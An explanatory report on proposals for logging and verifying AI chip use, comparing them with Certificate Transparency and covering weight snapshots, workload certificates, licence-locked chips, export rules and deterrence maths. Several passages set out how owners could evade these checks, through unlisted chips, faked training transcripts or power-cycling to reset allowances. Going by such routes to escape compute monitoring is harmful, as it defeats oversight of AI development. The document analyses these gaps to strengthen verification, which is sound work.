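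Even well-run programs struggle to get new logs in time. In November 2025, three weeks before CAs could start issuing certificates that expire in 2027, Apple's list had usable logs for those certificates from only one operator. Logs from six more operators followed in time. In the thread under DeBlasio's *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (2025), Apple's Bailey Basile complained of having to beg operators for new logs every autumn.

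### What a new log would inherit

A public log of AI chip use would need several operators from the start, at least some of them independent of the chip owners. Mirrors and witnesses suit this better than separate logs, because rival companies or states could each hold the same list and refuse to sign any list that contradicted it. If the log were published as static files, small organisations could read it without the operator having to pay for a large database, though the cost would also depend on how often chips reported.

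A failed chip usage log would be harder to replace than a failed certificate log. A new website certificate now lasts 200 days at most, so within months nobody depends on the old log. When a DigiCert log outgrew its tested size in 2025, *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Ayer, 2025) could therefore recommend closing it to new entries and keeping it online until its certificates expired. But a chip usage record might matter years later, when an inspector compares it with a finished model. The operators would need to agree in advance on who keeps the old records, how a successor log takes them over, and how to notify the programs that check them of the change.

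## From 2023: proposals for AI chips to record their own use

Certificate Transparency publishes documents that CAs were already producing. AI chips produce no comparable document, so anyone who wants to log their use must first design the entries. For now, governments rely on developers' own figures. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of what chip hardware could do for regulators, that neither the Act nor the order created a technical way to check what developers report. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed that the chips themselves produce evidence of how they are used.

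### Snapshots of a model in training

Most later proposals refer to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which describes a way to detect large training runs that break an agreed rule. (Chinchilla was a 2022 language model.) The scheme assumes that a developer wants to cheat but will do so only if it can still appear to comply.

A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights into shards and put one on each chip. Every training step changes the shard. Shavit would use the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, to take snapshots at random moments:

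1. The firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the shard to storage that the developer controls.
2. It computes a hash of the shard.
3. It either writes the hash to a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can alter, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. If it uses the server, the chip can't resume work until the server acknowledges the hash.

The hash keeps the weights secret but prevents the developer from later presenting different weights as the ones it used. Snapshots must happen at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. The chip must also run only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and the manufacturer must sign only versions that take snapshots. Nvidia has used a similar firmware restriction to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards.

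The firmware can't easily identify which part of the memory holds the weights, or detect whether the chip is training a model. Data centers also use the same chips for other work, such as simulating the climate. Shavit concedes that until someone solves this problem, owners will have to exempt some of their chips. His guarantee covers only the chips that an owner allows the inspector to monitor.

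### Checking the developer's account

An inspector cannot interpret a hash of one shard without a record of where the shard came from, so Shavit requires the developer to keep a training transcript. It contains the settings and random seed for the run, the training data in the order the developer used it, and checkpoints (complete copies of the weights saved at intervals). The developer first gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the transcript itself into a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world.

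Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector repeats only parts of it. She picks two neighbouring checkpoints, W₁ and W₂, starts from W₁ and trains on the data that the transcript lists between them. This gives her own version of the second checkpoint, W₂′. She accepts the segment if the two versions are close enough:

‖W₂ − W₂′‖ < ε

The tolerance ε is necessary because small irregularities in the hardware make two runs of the same training diverge. Hashes can't measure how close two results are, so the inspector uses them only to confirm that the developer has not swapped the files. She uses the repeated training to test whether those files describe a real run. If they do, and the weights match the chip's snapshot, she can check the run against rules on its size, its data or the abilities of the finished model.

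A developer might instead invent a transcript that leads to the right weights. Most crudely, it could claim that the snapshot shows the model's random starting weights. It could also present one long run as several short ones. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. He also suggests that the developer commit to its settings and data before training begins, when it can't yet know which weights the snapshots will capture. But it isn't clear that this works when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

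Researchers first designed this kind of partial repetition to let people prove they had trained a particular model, and others soon found ways to fool it. Shavit's inspector faces a harder opponent in a developer hiding a forbidden run, who knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on faking another transcript than the original run cost. Shavit left a provably secure method to later research, and Ansari found in April 2026 that it was still at the research stage.

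### How many chips to inspect

Shavit proposes physical inspections rather than reports sent over a network, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its protections. Inspectors would visit data centers, or owners would send selected chips to a neutral site. Inspectors would check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They wouldn't need to examine every chip, because finding evidence of a forbidden run on one is enough.

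Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them hold such evidence. A chip picked at random has a 99% chance of being innocent. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one guilty chip is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95%. But the inspector picks from a list, and the calculation assumes that the list is complete. If the owner has left 900 of the 1,000 guilty chips off it, the same sample has only a 26% chance of including one of the remaining 100. If all 1,000 are missing, she could inspect every chip on the list and find nothing.

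Shavit gives a general formula for s, the number of chips to inspect in each period of M days:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × M/T, where q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fM))

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H is the number of operations in the run, and T is its length in days. The owner has C chips, each of which performs a operations a day and takes an average of f snapshots a day. The run needs at least H/aT chips, so H/aTC is the share of the owner's chips that took part. The expression in the last bracket is the chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot during the period. With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, that chance is 95%. The factor M/T is there because a long run gives inspectors several chances to catch it.

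Shavit applied the formula to H100 chips, with a 90% chance of detection and year-long runs of various sizes:

| Operations in the run | H100s needed | Inspections a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year if the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
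| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | Not possible with so few chips | 58 |

To detect a run slightly above the executive order's threshold, an inspector would thus have to check about five chips a month at a company with 100,000. Smaller runs are much harder to find because they leave evidence on fewer chips, and faster chips make detection harder for the same reason. A snapshot taken before a run reaches the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped in time, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit.

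He estimated that about 232 inspectors could find any run of 10²⁵ operations in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the stock of chips, and the stock he assumed was more than five times the world's total in 2022.

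Governments would have to compile the list of chips. Shavit proposes a directory of chip owners, which would start with a count at the factories and track each chip through every sale. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips, so the count is feasible. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs, and governments might not be able to find them all. Certificate Transparency needs no such directory, because browsers reject unlogged certificates.

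### Counters on the chip and registries in the data center

Two American research institutes took up the idea in 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, written for CNAS by Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024), aims to serve national security while protecting chip users' privacy. In what CNAS calls verification, a chip's user makes a claim that another party can check, such as how much computing a training run took or which data went into it. The chip backs the claim with a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. A developer can use this to prove something about one run, but it doesn't by itself reveal another run that the developer makes no claim about.

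According to Ansari, Kulp and colleagues at RAND noted that Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters for operations, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power use. They suggested adapting these counters, and proposed licences that a chip would need to keep running at full speed. Reusing the counters would be the cheapest way to measure chip use, but Ansari thinks it would also be the easiest to cheat. Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware's interfaces can reach them.

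*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also discusses records that the data center keeps. The operator enters what its chips have done in a registry, and an inspector checks the entries, partly by repeating some of the work in a data center that both sides trust. The operator must then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

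For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the inspector can confirm 6.9 million, 300,000 remain unexplained. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the rate Shavit uses for the H100, that is enough for about 10²⁴ operations, or 1% of the executive order's threshold. A gap this size at one data center is no great concern, but a hundred such data centers could together reach the threshold in a month if the developer can train one model across many sites, which Scher and Thiergart expect to become easier. Neither a registry nor this calculation covers a data center that the inspector doesn't know about.

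The operator writes the registry and has a motive to falsify it, so Scher and Thiergart look for evidence from a device that the operator doesn't control. One candidate is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes it as a "guarantee processor" that makes verifiable claims about what an AI chip has done and will do. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the registry. It would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

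### Signed measurements

In August 2024, specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy held a workshop on such mechanisms. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out the results in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They use the term "compute accounting" for the measurements themselves, while Scher and Thiergart use it for the sum. Meters on the chip would count clock cycles or another sign of activity, ideally within a trusted execution environment, and the chip would sign the readings with its own key. The verifier would receive the matching public key before measurement starts, so it could tell which chip the readings came from.

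A regulator could add up the readings from every chip in a training run and compare the total with a legal threshold. Each chip would sign its readings, so the regulator could detect any later change to them. But the owner could tamper with the meter before the chip signs a reading, or split the run across several data centers so that no regulator sees all of it.

The signatures also don't stop an owner from sending the readings of 5,000 chips and withholding those of another 5,000 that worked on the same model. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want regulators to know which chips formed the cluster. A chip could identify its neighbours by their cryptographic keys and exchange data only with those it recognises. This would be hard to build, since a single chip or network switch can detect only the devices connected to it, not the layout of the whole cluster.

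### Workload certificates

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose the most ambitious solution to missing records. Chips would sign workload certificates, which are usage records unrelated to website certificates. A certificate might state that a developer trained a certain model with certain code and data, or that a certain model produced a piece of text from a given prompt.

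The developer declares whether a job will train a model or run a finished one, and where in memory the weights and data will be. System software on the chip then checks the declaration, or signs a record of the data so that the inspector can check it later. Checking is difficult because a developer could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as harmless output. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

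They write that secure boot may be able to ensure that the developer can't delete a workload certificate or avoid making one. Secure boot is a feature that lets a chip start only with software that an approved party has signed. If it works, and the owner can't turn it off, the approved software is present whenever the chip computes and can keep track of every job. Baker and colleagues suggest four ways for an inspector to find out whether the owner has handed over all the certificates:

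- **A protected count.** The chip stores the number of certificates it has made where only the approved software can change it. If the chip reports 412 and the owner has supplied 409, three are missing. The inspector puts a fresh random number in her request, and the chip signs it with the answer, so the owner can't send her an old reply.
- **Continuous memory.** The chip keeps the certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and proves that it has had power throughout. For instance, the inspector could give it a password at start-up and ask for it back later.
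- **A total of computing time.** Each certificate states how many chip-hours the job took. If the inspector knows how many chips the owner has and that they ran almost constantly, the certificates have to add up to the total.
- **Receipts.** The chip sends out its certificates at intervals and loses some of its functions if no confirmation arrives in time. This is a form of the licensing that *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) would bring to existing chips through a firmware update.

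A protected count on the chip would include jobs that the owner kept out of the log, because the count would come from the software that runs the jobs. Certificate Transparency has no equivalent, since a signed tree head counts only the certificates that reached the log.

An owner could evade the count by mixing in altered chips that keep no records. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip require signed proof that neighbouring chips run the approved software. The certificates still can't reveal a data center full of undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues leave that problem to other means, including intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

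Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware is weak. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's systems for protecting data and software on a chip. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-center chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. DigiCert, by contrast, could withdraw its CT2 log after losing control of the key. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that would observe the chips from outside.

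### How close the designs are to use

Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about them or enforcing rules. It rates each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings come from published work between 2022 and 2026, not from tests, and where sources disagreed Ansari chose the more cautious view. These are the ones that matter most for usage records:

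| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' billing records; rough estimates from electricity use; physical inspection |
| Near-term | A registry of chips and their owners; locating chips by the delay of their signals |
| Requires R&D | Meters on the chip; proof of training, including Shavit's scheme; attestation of AI workloads; flexHEG |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed with their keys |

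Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing. Those records don't cover companies that own their chips, and no single provider can see the whole of a run that a customer has split among several. The methods for chips to attest to their own use all still need research. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use 4 years after that. If work had started when the survey appeared in April 2026, the chips would be common between late 2031 and 2034.

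*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, is more hopeful, judging that states could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its plan need not wait for a new generation of AI chips, because it relies on installing purpose-built verification hardware and on a data center that both sides have checked. The estimate is compatible with Ansari's, which rates what exists now, because it depends on a large investment that states have yet to make. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), a chip-design paper, still describes the enforcement mechanisms in particular as largely policy proposals.

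How secure the chips need to be depends on who wants to cheat. Ansari expects companies to look mainly for software weaknesses, which known techniques can address. A state can open a chip in a laboratory and alter its circuits, but can't realistically do this to thousands of chips. Ansari worries more about a state that plants a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run. Since no chip is secure against a state, Ansari would accept hardware on which tampering leaves traces an inspector can find.

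### Records for an inspector

Every design in which a chip signs its own records assumes that the owner can't extract the signing key, because anyone who has the key can sign whatever they like. Each also assumes that the record matches the computation, which a signature can't prove.

The proposals would also all send the records to an inspector or a regulator, not to the public. They are designed to keep models, data and code confidential, and most of their cryptography limits what even the inspector learns. Shavit comes closest to a public log when he suggests that responsible companies publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs. He expects this to show that the method works and to encourage an industry standard, but acknowledges that it wouldn't prove that a company had no other runs.

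Shavit, Ansari, and Baker et al. use nuclear inspections as a precedent, so the comparison with certificate logs in this table does not come from them.

| | Certificate logs | Proposed chip records |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A certificate that ties a website's name to a key | A hash of weights, a count of operations or a description of a job |
| Author | A CA, which wants its customers' certificates to work | The chip, or the operator of the data center, which may want to hide a run |
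| Reader | Anyone, but mostly monitors and domain owners | An inspector or regulator with confidential access |
| Relying party | The browser, which checks for SCTs at each connection | Usually none while the chip is working; the inspector relies on the record afterwards |
| Sanction | Browsers refuse the certificate, and their makers can distrust the CA | Whatever a law or treaty provides, once an inspector has found a violation or the owner has refused to cooperate |

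## From 2024: what could make chip owners log

Browser makers could force CAs to log because a forged certificate has no value until somebody else's browser accepts it. But a company can use a secretly trained model to write software or train its successor, and a state can use one to search for weaknesses in a rival's networks, without showing the model to outsiders or getting anyone's approval. So by default the chips' owner loses nothing by leaving the training run out of a log.

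Most owners depend on outsiders in other ways: they want customers, new chips, firmware updates, import permits or tolerable relations with other states. Whoever controls one of these could withhold it from an owner who doesn't log. Some of these controls already exist for other purposes, but nobody appears to have designed one to enforce chip logging the way browsers enforce certificate logging.

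### Phones that check Apple's servers

Apple built the closest working equivalent in 2024, to protect its users' privacy. An iPhone runs small AI models itself and sends harder requests to Apple's servers. Encryption protects a request on the way, but the server has to decrypt it to answer, so the user would normally have to trust whoever runs the server. With Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in June 2024, the phone first checks the server's software against a public log:

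1. Apple finishes a version of the server software, computes hashes of it and adds them to an append-only log. It promises to publish the software itself within 90 days, so that outside researchers can look for ways it might leak data.
2. When a server starts, a security processor inside it hashes the software that is actually running. It signs an attestation that ties this hash to a public key for encrypting requests.
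3. The phone receives attestations from several servers, with proofs that their software is in the log.
4. The phone checks that the signatures come from genuine Apple hardware and that the hashes match logged software.
5. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it, and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address.
6. One of the servers computes the answer, returns it and deletes the user's data.

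If Apple altered a server's software without logging the change, phones would not send data to that server. If Apple logged the altered software, researchers might find the alteration. As with certificates, the check runs on the device of the person it protects. Apple could introduce this check easily because it makes both the phones and the servers, just as Google could pin its own keys because it owned both the browser and the websites.

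An AI company's customers could use the same method to demand usage records. Their software would refuse to send queries unless the server attested that it was running a model whose training record was in a public log. A company with an unlogged model would lose those customers. However, the attestation would show only which model was answering, so the company might still have invented the training record.

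The larger gap is private use, because customers' phones never connect to the machines that train a model or run one for the company's own staff. Apple could train a model on identical servers with unlogged software, and every iPhone would keep working normally. A company could also use a secret model to write training data for the one it sells, and so profit from the secret training run even though the history of the model it sells is logged.

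### Chips that need a licence

The check can cover private use only if it is in something the owner can't do without, and the obvious candidate is the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that stops working unless its owner keeps obtaining permission. The permission is an offline licence, a short signed message that the owner can carry to the chip on a storage device if the data center has no internet connection.

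The chip first generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. An authoriser, such as a regulator, signs a licence for that nonce, and the chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the chip increases its usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice; Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an old licence at about 1 in 10²⁵. The chip doesn't need an order to switch off, which matters because an owner could shield it from outside signals.

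Because the owner has physical access to the chips, Petrie would scatter thousands of small security blocks through each one. Each block would have its own counter and control a simple but essential task, such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. A state that takes part in designing or making the chips would be harder to stop.

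Petrie suggests that later versions could accept licences only for particular model weights or approved jobs. This would make the chip compliance-locked, meaning it would refuse work that breaks a rule. The blocks could also sign a record of the computations they had allowed. Making the next licence depend on that record would give the owner a reason to log, though Petrie doesn't propose this.

An invented scheme shows how this might work. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and starts with an allowance of ten days at that speed, or 8.64 × 10²⁰ operations. Each week, the following happens:

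1. The chip signs a numbered usage record stating how many operations it has performed since the last one, say 6 × 10²⁰.
2. The owner submits the record to a public log, and the log's operator returns an inclusion proof and a signed tree head.
3. The owner sends the record and the proof to the authoriser, along with the chip's new nonces.
4. The authoriser checks the chip's signature, the proof, and that no earlier record is missing from the sequence.
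5. The authoriser signs a licence that restores exactly the 6 × 10²⁰ operations in the record.
6. The chip checks the licence, and its allowance returns to ten days.

If the owner doesn't log the record, the chip receives no licence and stops about three days later. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 10,000 idle chips would cost their owner $480,000 a day. A website has a similar loss when browsers refuse its certificate.

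Restoring only the declared amount also discourages under-reporting. If the owner found a way to make the record show 1 × 10²⁰ while the security blocks still counted correctly, the allowance would return to only 3.64 × 10²⁰, which is too little for another week like the last. But in Petrie's design the allowance falls to zero whenever the chip loses power, and the authoriser can't tell whether the owner lost the remaining operations or had already used them in secret. An owner could therefore run an unlogged job, cut the power and ask for a fresh allowance. To prevent this, the authoriser would have to limit restarts, or the chip would need a counter that survives a loss of power.

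The size of the allowance determines how much an owner can compute after deciding to stop logging. These are the figures for a cluster of 100,000 such chips:

| Allowance at full speed | Operations possible without logging | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 9% |
| 10 days | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | 86% |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 259% |

A short allowance limits cheating but makes an outage more damaging. If the data center loses its connection to the authoriser, its chips keep working only until their allowances run out. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. These licences don't help after a power cut, though, because losing power empties every counter. A data center that got its electricity back before its network would have no working chips until somebody delivered new licences.

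A log failure would also delay licences unless the owner could use another log. The authoriser could accept an operator's signed promise to add the record later, but a dishonest operator could break that promise, as with SCTs.

Theft of the authoriser's private key would be worse, because the thief could license any chip without a log entry. Petrie's chips have the matching public key fixed in their circuits, so nobody can change it after manufacture. Petrie proposes using a different key for each batch of chips, which would limit the damage, and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

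The number of signatures required for a licence is another compromise. If any three of five parties can issue one, a thief needs three keys, and the chips stop only if three parties lose their keys or refuse to sign. If four must sign, a thief needs four keys, but any two parties can stop the chips. Destroying too many keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, though each copy must also be guarded.

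None of this affects chips already sold, since nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip. Petrie's earlier proposal for licensing through firmware could reach some of them, but it would be easier to defeat physically, and the owner would have to install the update. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would provide half the total after ten months and an eighth after thirty. They would still be useful to a cheat, because 10,000 unlocked H100s at full speed can perform 10²⁶ operations in under four months.

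### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia makes most of the chips in question and opposes building remote controls into them. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a 2025 blog post by Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, points out that the company's processors also run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. A fault or break-in could therefore endanger people who have nothing to do with AI training. Reber called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (quoted in GamingOnLinux, *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, 2025).

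Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. This American chip from the 1990s encrypted telephone calls but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the government's access while keeping the encryption. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to speak up, since customers who suspect a hidden switch may buy elsewhere. China's internet regulator was demanding documents about a supposed backdoor in the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, the company prefers security software that the user controls.

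Petrie's design avoids some of these dangers. The chip stores no secret that an attacker could extract, and it has no "off" command for a hacker to send. A law could limit the requirement to processors for large AI data centers, which would exempt scanners and cars. But an attacker could still stop chips by cutting off their licences for long enough, and Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the security blocks could prevent legitimate use.

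The authoriser could also be incompetent. Browser makers could block the certificates with eMudhra's guessable keys within days, but a similar mistake in a key fixed inside millions of chips would last as long as the chips.

Even a competent authoriser would have great power. A government that issued licences for exported chips could shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute, or withhold licences from a domestic company that had displeased it. Google has somewhat similar power over CAs, but a website whose CA loses Chrome's trust can get a certificate from another CA, whereas a chip owner could not choose another authoriser.

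Requiring several independent parties to approve each licence, as Petrie suggests, would make such abuse harder. The parties might be rival states, with enough signatures required that no state could secretly license its own chips, but few enough that no state could shut down the others' chips by refusing to sign. In a scheme tied to logging, the parties could also commit to issuing a licence whenever the proof is valid. An owner who was refused could then use the logged record to show outsiders that the refusal was unjustified. But this would not restart the chips, so a country that depends on them would still have good reason to reject the scheme.

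### Suppliers and cloud companies

A chip without a lock can keep working without its maker's permission, but most owners still want repairs, firmware updates and the next generation of chips from the maker. Nvidia could make these conditional on logging. It has begun to do something similar for location. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers show American export-control inspectors which chips they have and where the chips are.

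Fleet Intelligence runs an open-source program on each server that collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program only reads data, which is consistent with Nvidia's rejection of kill switches. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, it also attests that the hardware is genuine. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, about a fortieth of the data-center chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone.

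It is unclear what a neocloud would lose by refusing. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A neocloud might lose official partner status, at least in Southeast Asia, if the unconfirmed report behind Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* is right.

Nvidia has also shown that it will stop selling to a customer. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the company had put Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China but had found no proof.

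A no-sale list is a serious threat to a company that needs more chips every year, but a weak one to an owner who already has enough for a secret run, since it affects only later purchases. An owner may also buy through intermediaries. Huang said that smuggled chips had passed through "our customers' customers' customer". Withholding firmware updates also has drawbacks, because the old firmware keeps working and its known security flaws make the chip's records less reliable.

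A cloud company has more immediate power over a developer who rents its chips, because it can stop the job. It could require daily proof that the developer had logged the previous day's use, and cut off the chips as soon as the developer stopped complying. This is the closest commercial equivalent to a browser's refusal to accept unlogged certificates. But the cloud company would lose revenue by cutting off a customer, and a strict company could lose business to a lenient competitor. Browser makers face less of this conflict because the CAs are not their customers. A large developer that owns its data centers would have to enforce the requirement on itself.

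### Export conditions and laws

Governments could remove the advantage of being lenient by imposing the same condition on every supplier. The United States took a step towards this on 19 November 2026, when a new export rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came into force. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not legally import. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before shipping advanced AI chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The rule is provisional, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027.

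The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as roughly 16,000 units, and the limit equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. At full speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

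Unlike older export controls, the rule can affect chips already in place. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data center needs authorisation if it later starts using its chips to provide restricted access. Data centers already providing such access when the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", so the threat is again to their next purchase.

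The rule also treats missing information as a reason for suspicion. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, and if the center won't supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve that red flag before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it more strongly, advising suppliers that the government will presume they know of a prohibited use. Similarly, a browser can refuse a certificate with no SCT without proof that the certificate is forged.

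BIS could extend this approach by making public usage records a condition of every export licence, but it has not done so. According to the law firms, the present rule concerns who uses the chips, and the records stay with companies and officials. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts recipients headquartered in the United States, subject to reports that Katten describes as monthly. Malaysia's trade minister said that a planned rule there would require data centers to declare their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

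The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require chipmakers to verify where their advanced chips are, was still before Congress in early December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate of the chip bills who saw at most a 65% chance that at least a couple of them would pass.

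Chipmakers could comply with the bill through inspections, companies' own declarations or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

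Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But the Act would neither require records of what the chips compute nor disable a chip found in the wrong place. Foster wants to go further. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that he plans to propose operating licences for advanced processors in 2027, which each chip would have to verify before connecting. Congress could make logging a condition of such a licence, which would create a legal basis for something like the invented scheme, though nothing in the reports suggests that Foster intends this.

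The EU's AI Act comes closer to a duty to report computing. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks once its general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ training operations, or once it knows the model will. It must also document the computing it used. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine such companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These reports go to regulators and describe a model rather than the chips.

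The Act also has a gap for private use. Its duties mainly concern models that a company places on the EU market. According to the preamble, they should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The reporting duty might therefore never cover a secret model that helped only with the company's internal research.

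### Sanctions between states

A government can fine a company or seize its chips, but it can't do this to another state. If two states agreed to log their use of AI chips, each would have to make cheating unattractive to the other. A simple condition for this is

p × C > G

Here G is what a state gains by cheating, C is what it loses if others catch it, and p is the chance that they do. If G is 100 and C is 500, the state gains on average from cheating only when p is below 20%. At 15%, the expected loss is 75, which leaves the state 25 ahead on average, while at 30% the expected loss is 150, which leaves it 50 behind.

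The condition assumes that the cheat keeps the gain after detection. This is realistic for a trained model, because a state can copy the weights and hide them. If other states could make the cheat give up the model, the required chance of detection would fall to 100/600, or about 17%. Browser makers can take away a forger's gain by blocking the forged certificate.

Two complications raise the required chance. If other states would impose the penalty in only half of the cases they detected, the expected cost would halve and the chance of detection would have to exceed 40%. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. If an honest state has a chance f of being wrongly punished, the condition becomes

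(p − f) × C > G

With a 5% chance of a wrongful penalty, detection has to be more than 25% likely.

A log raises the chance of detecting some kinds of cheating more than others. Suppose inspectors who sample the listed chips have a 90% chance of finding a forbidden run, while intelligence agencies have a 10% chance of finding an unlisted data center. A state that can build such a center will use it for the forbidden run, so its chance of being caught is 10%, however good the records from the listed chips are. The loss from being caught would then have to exceed 1,000 to deter it.

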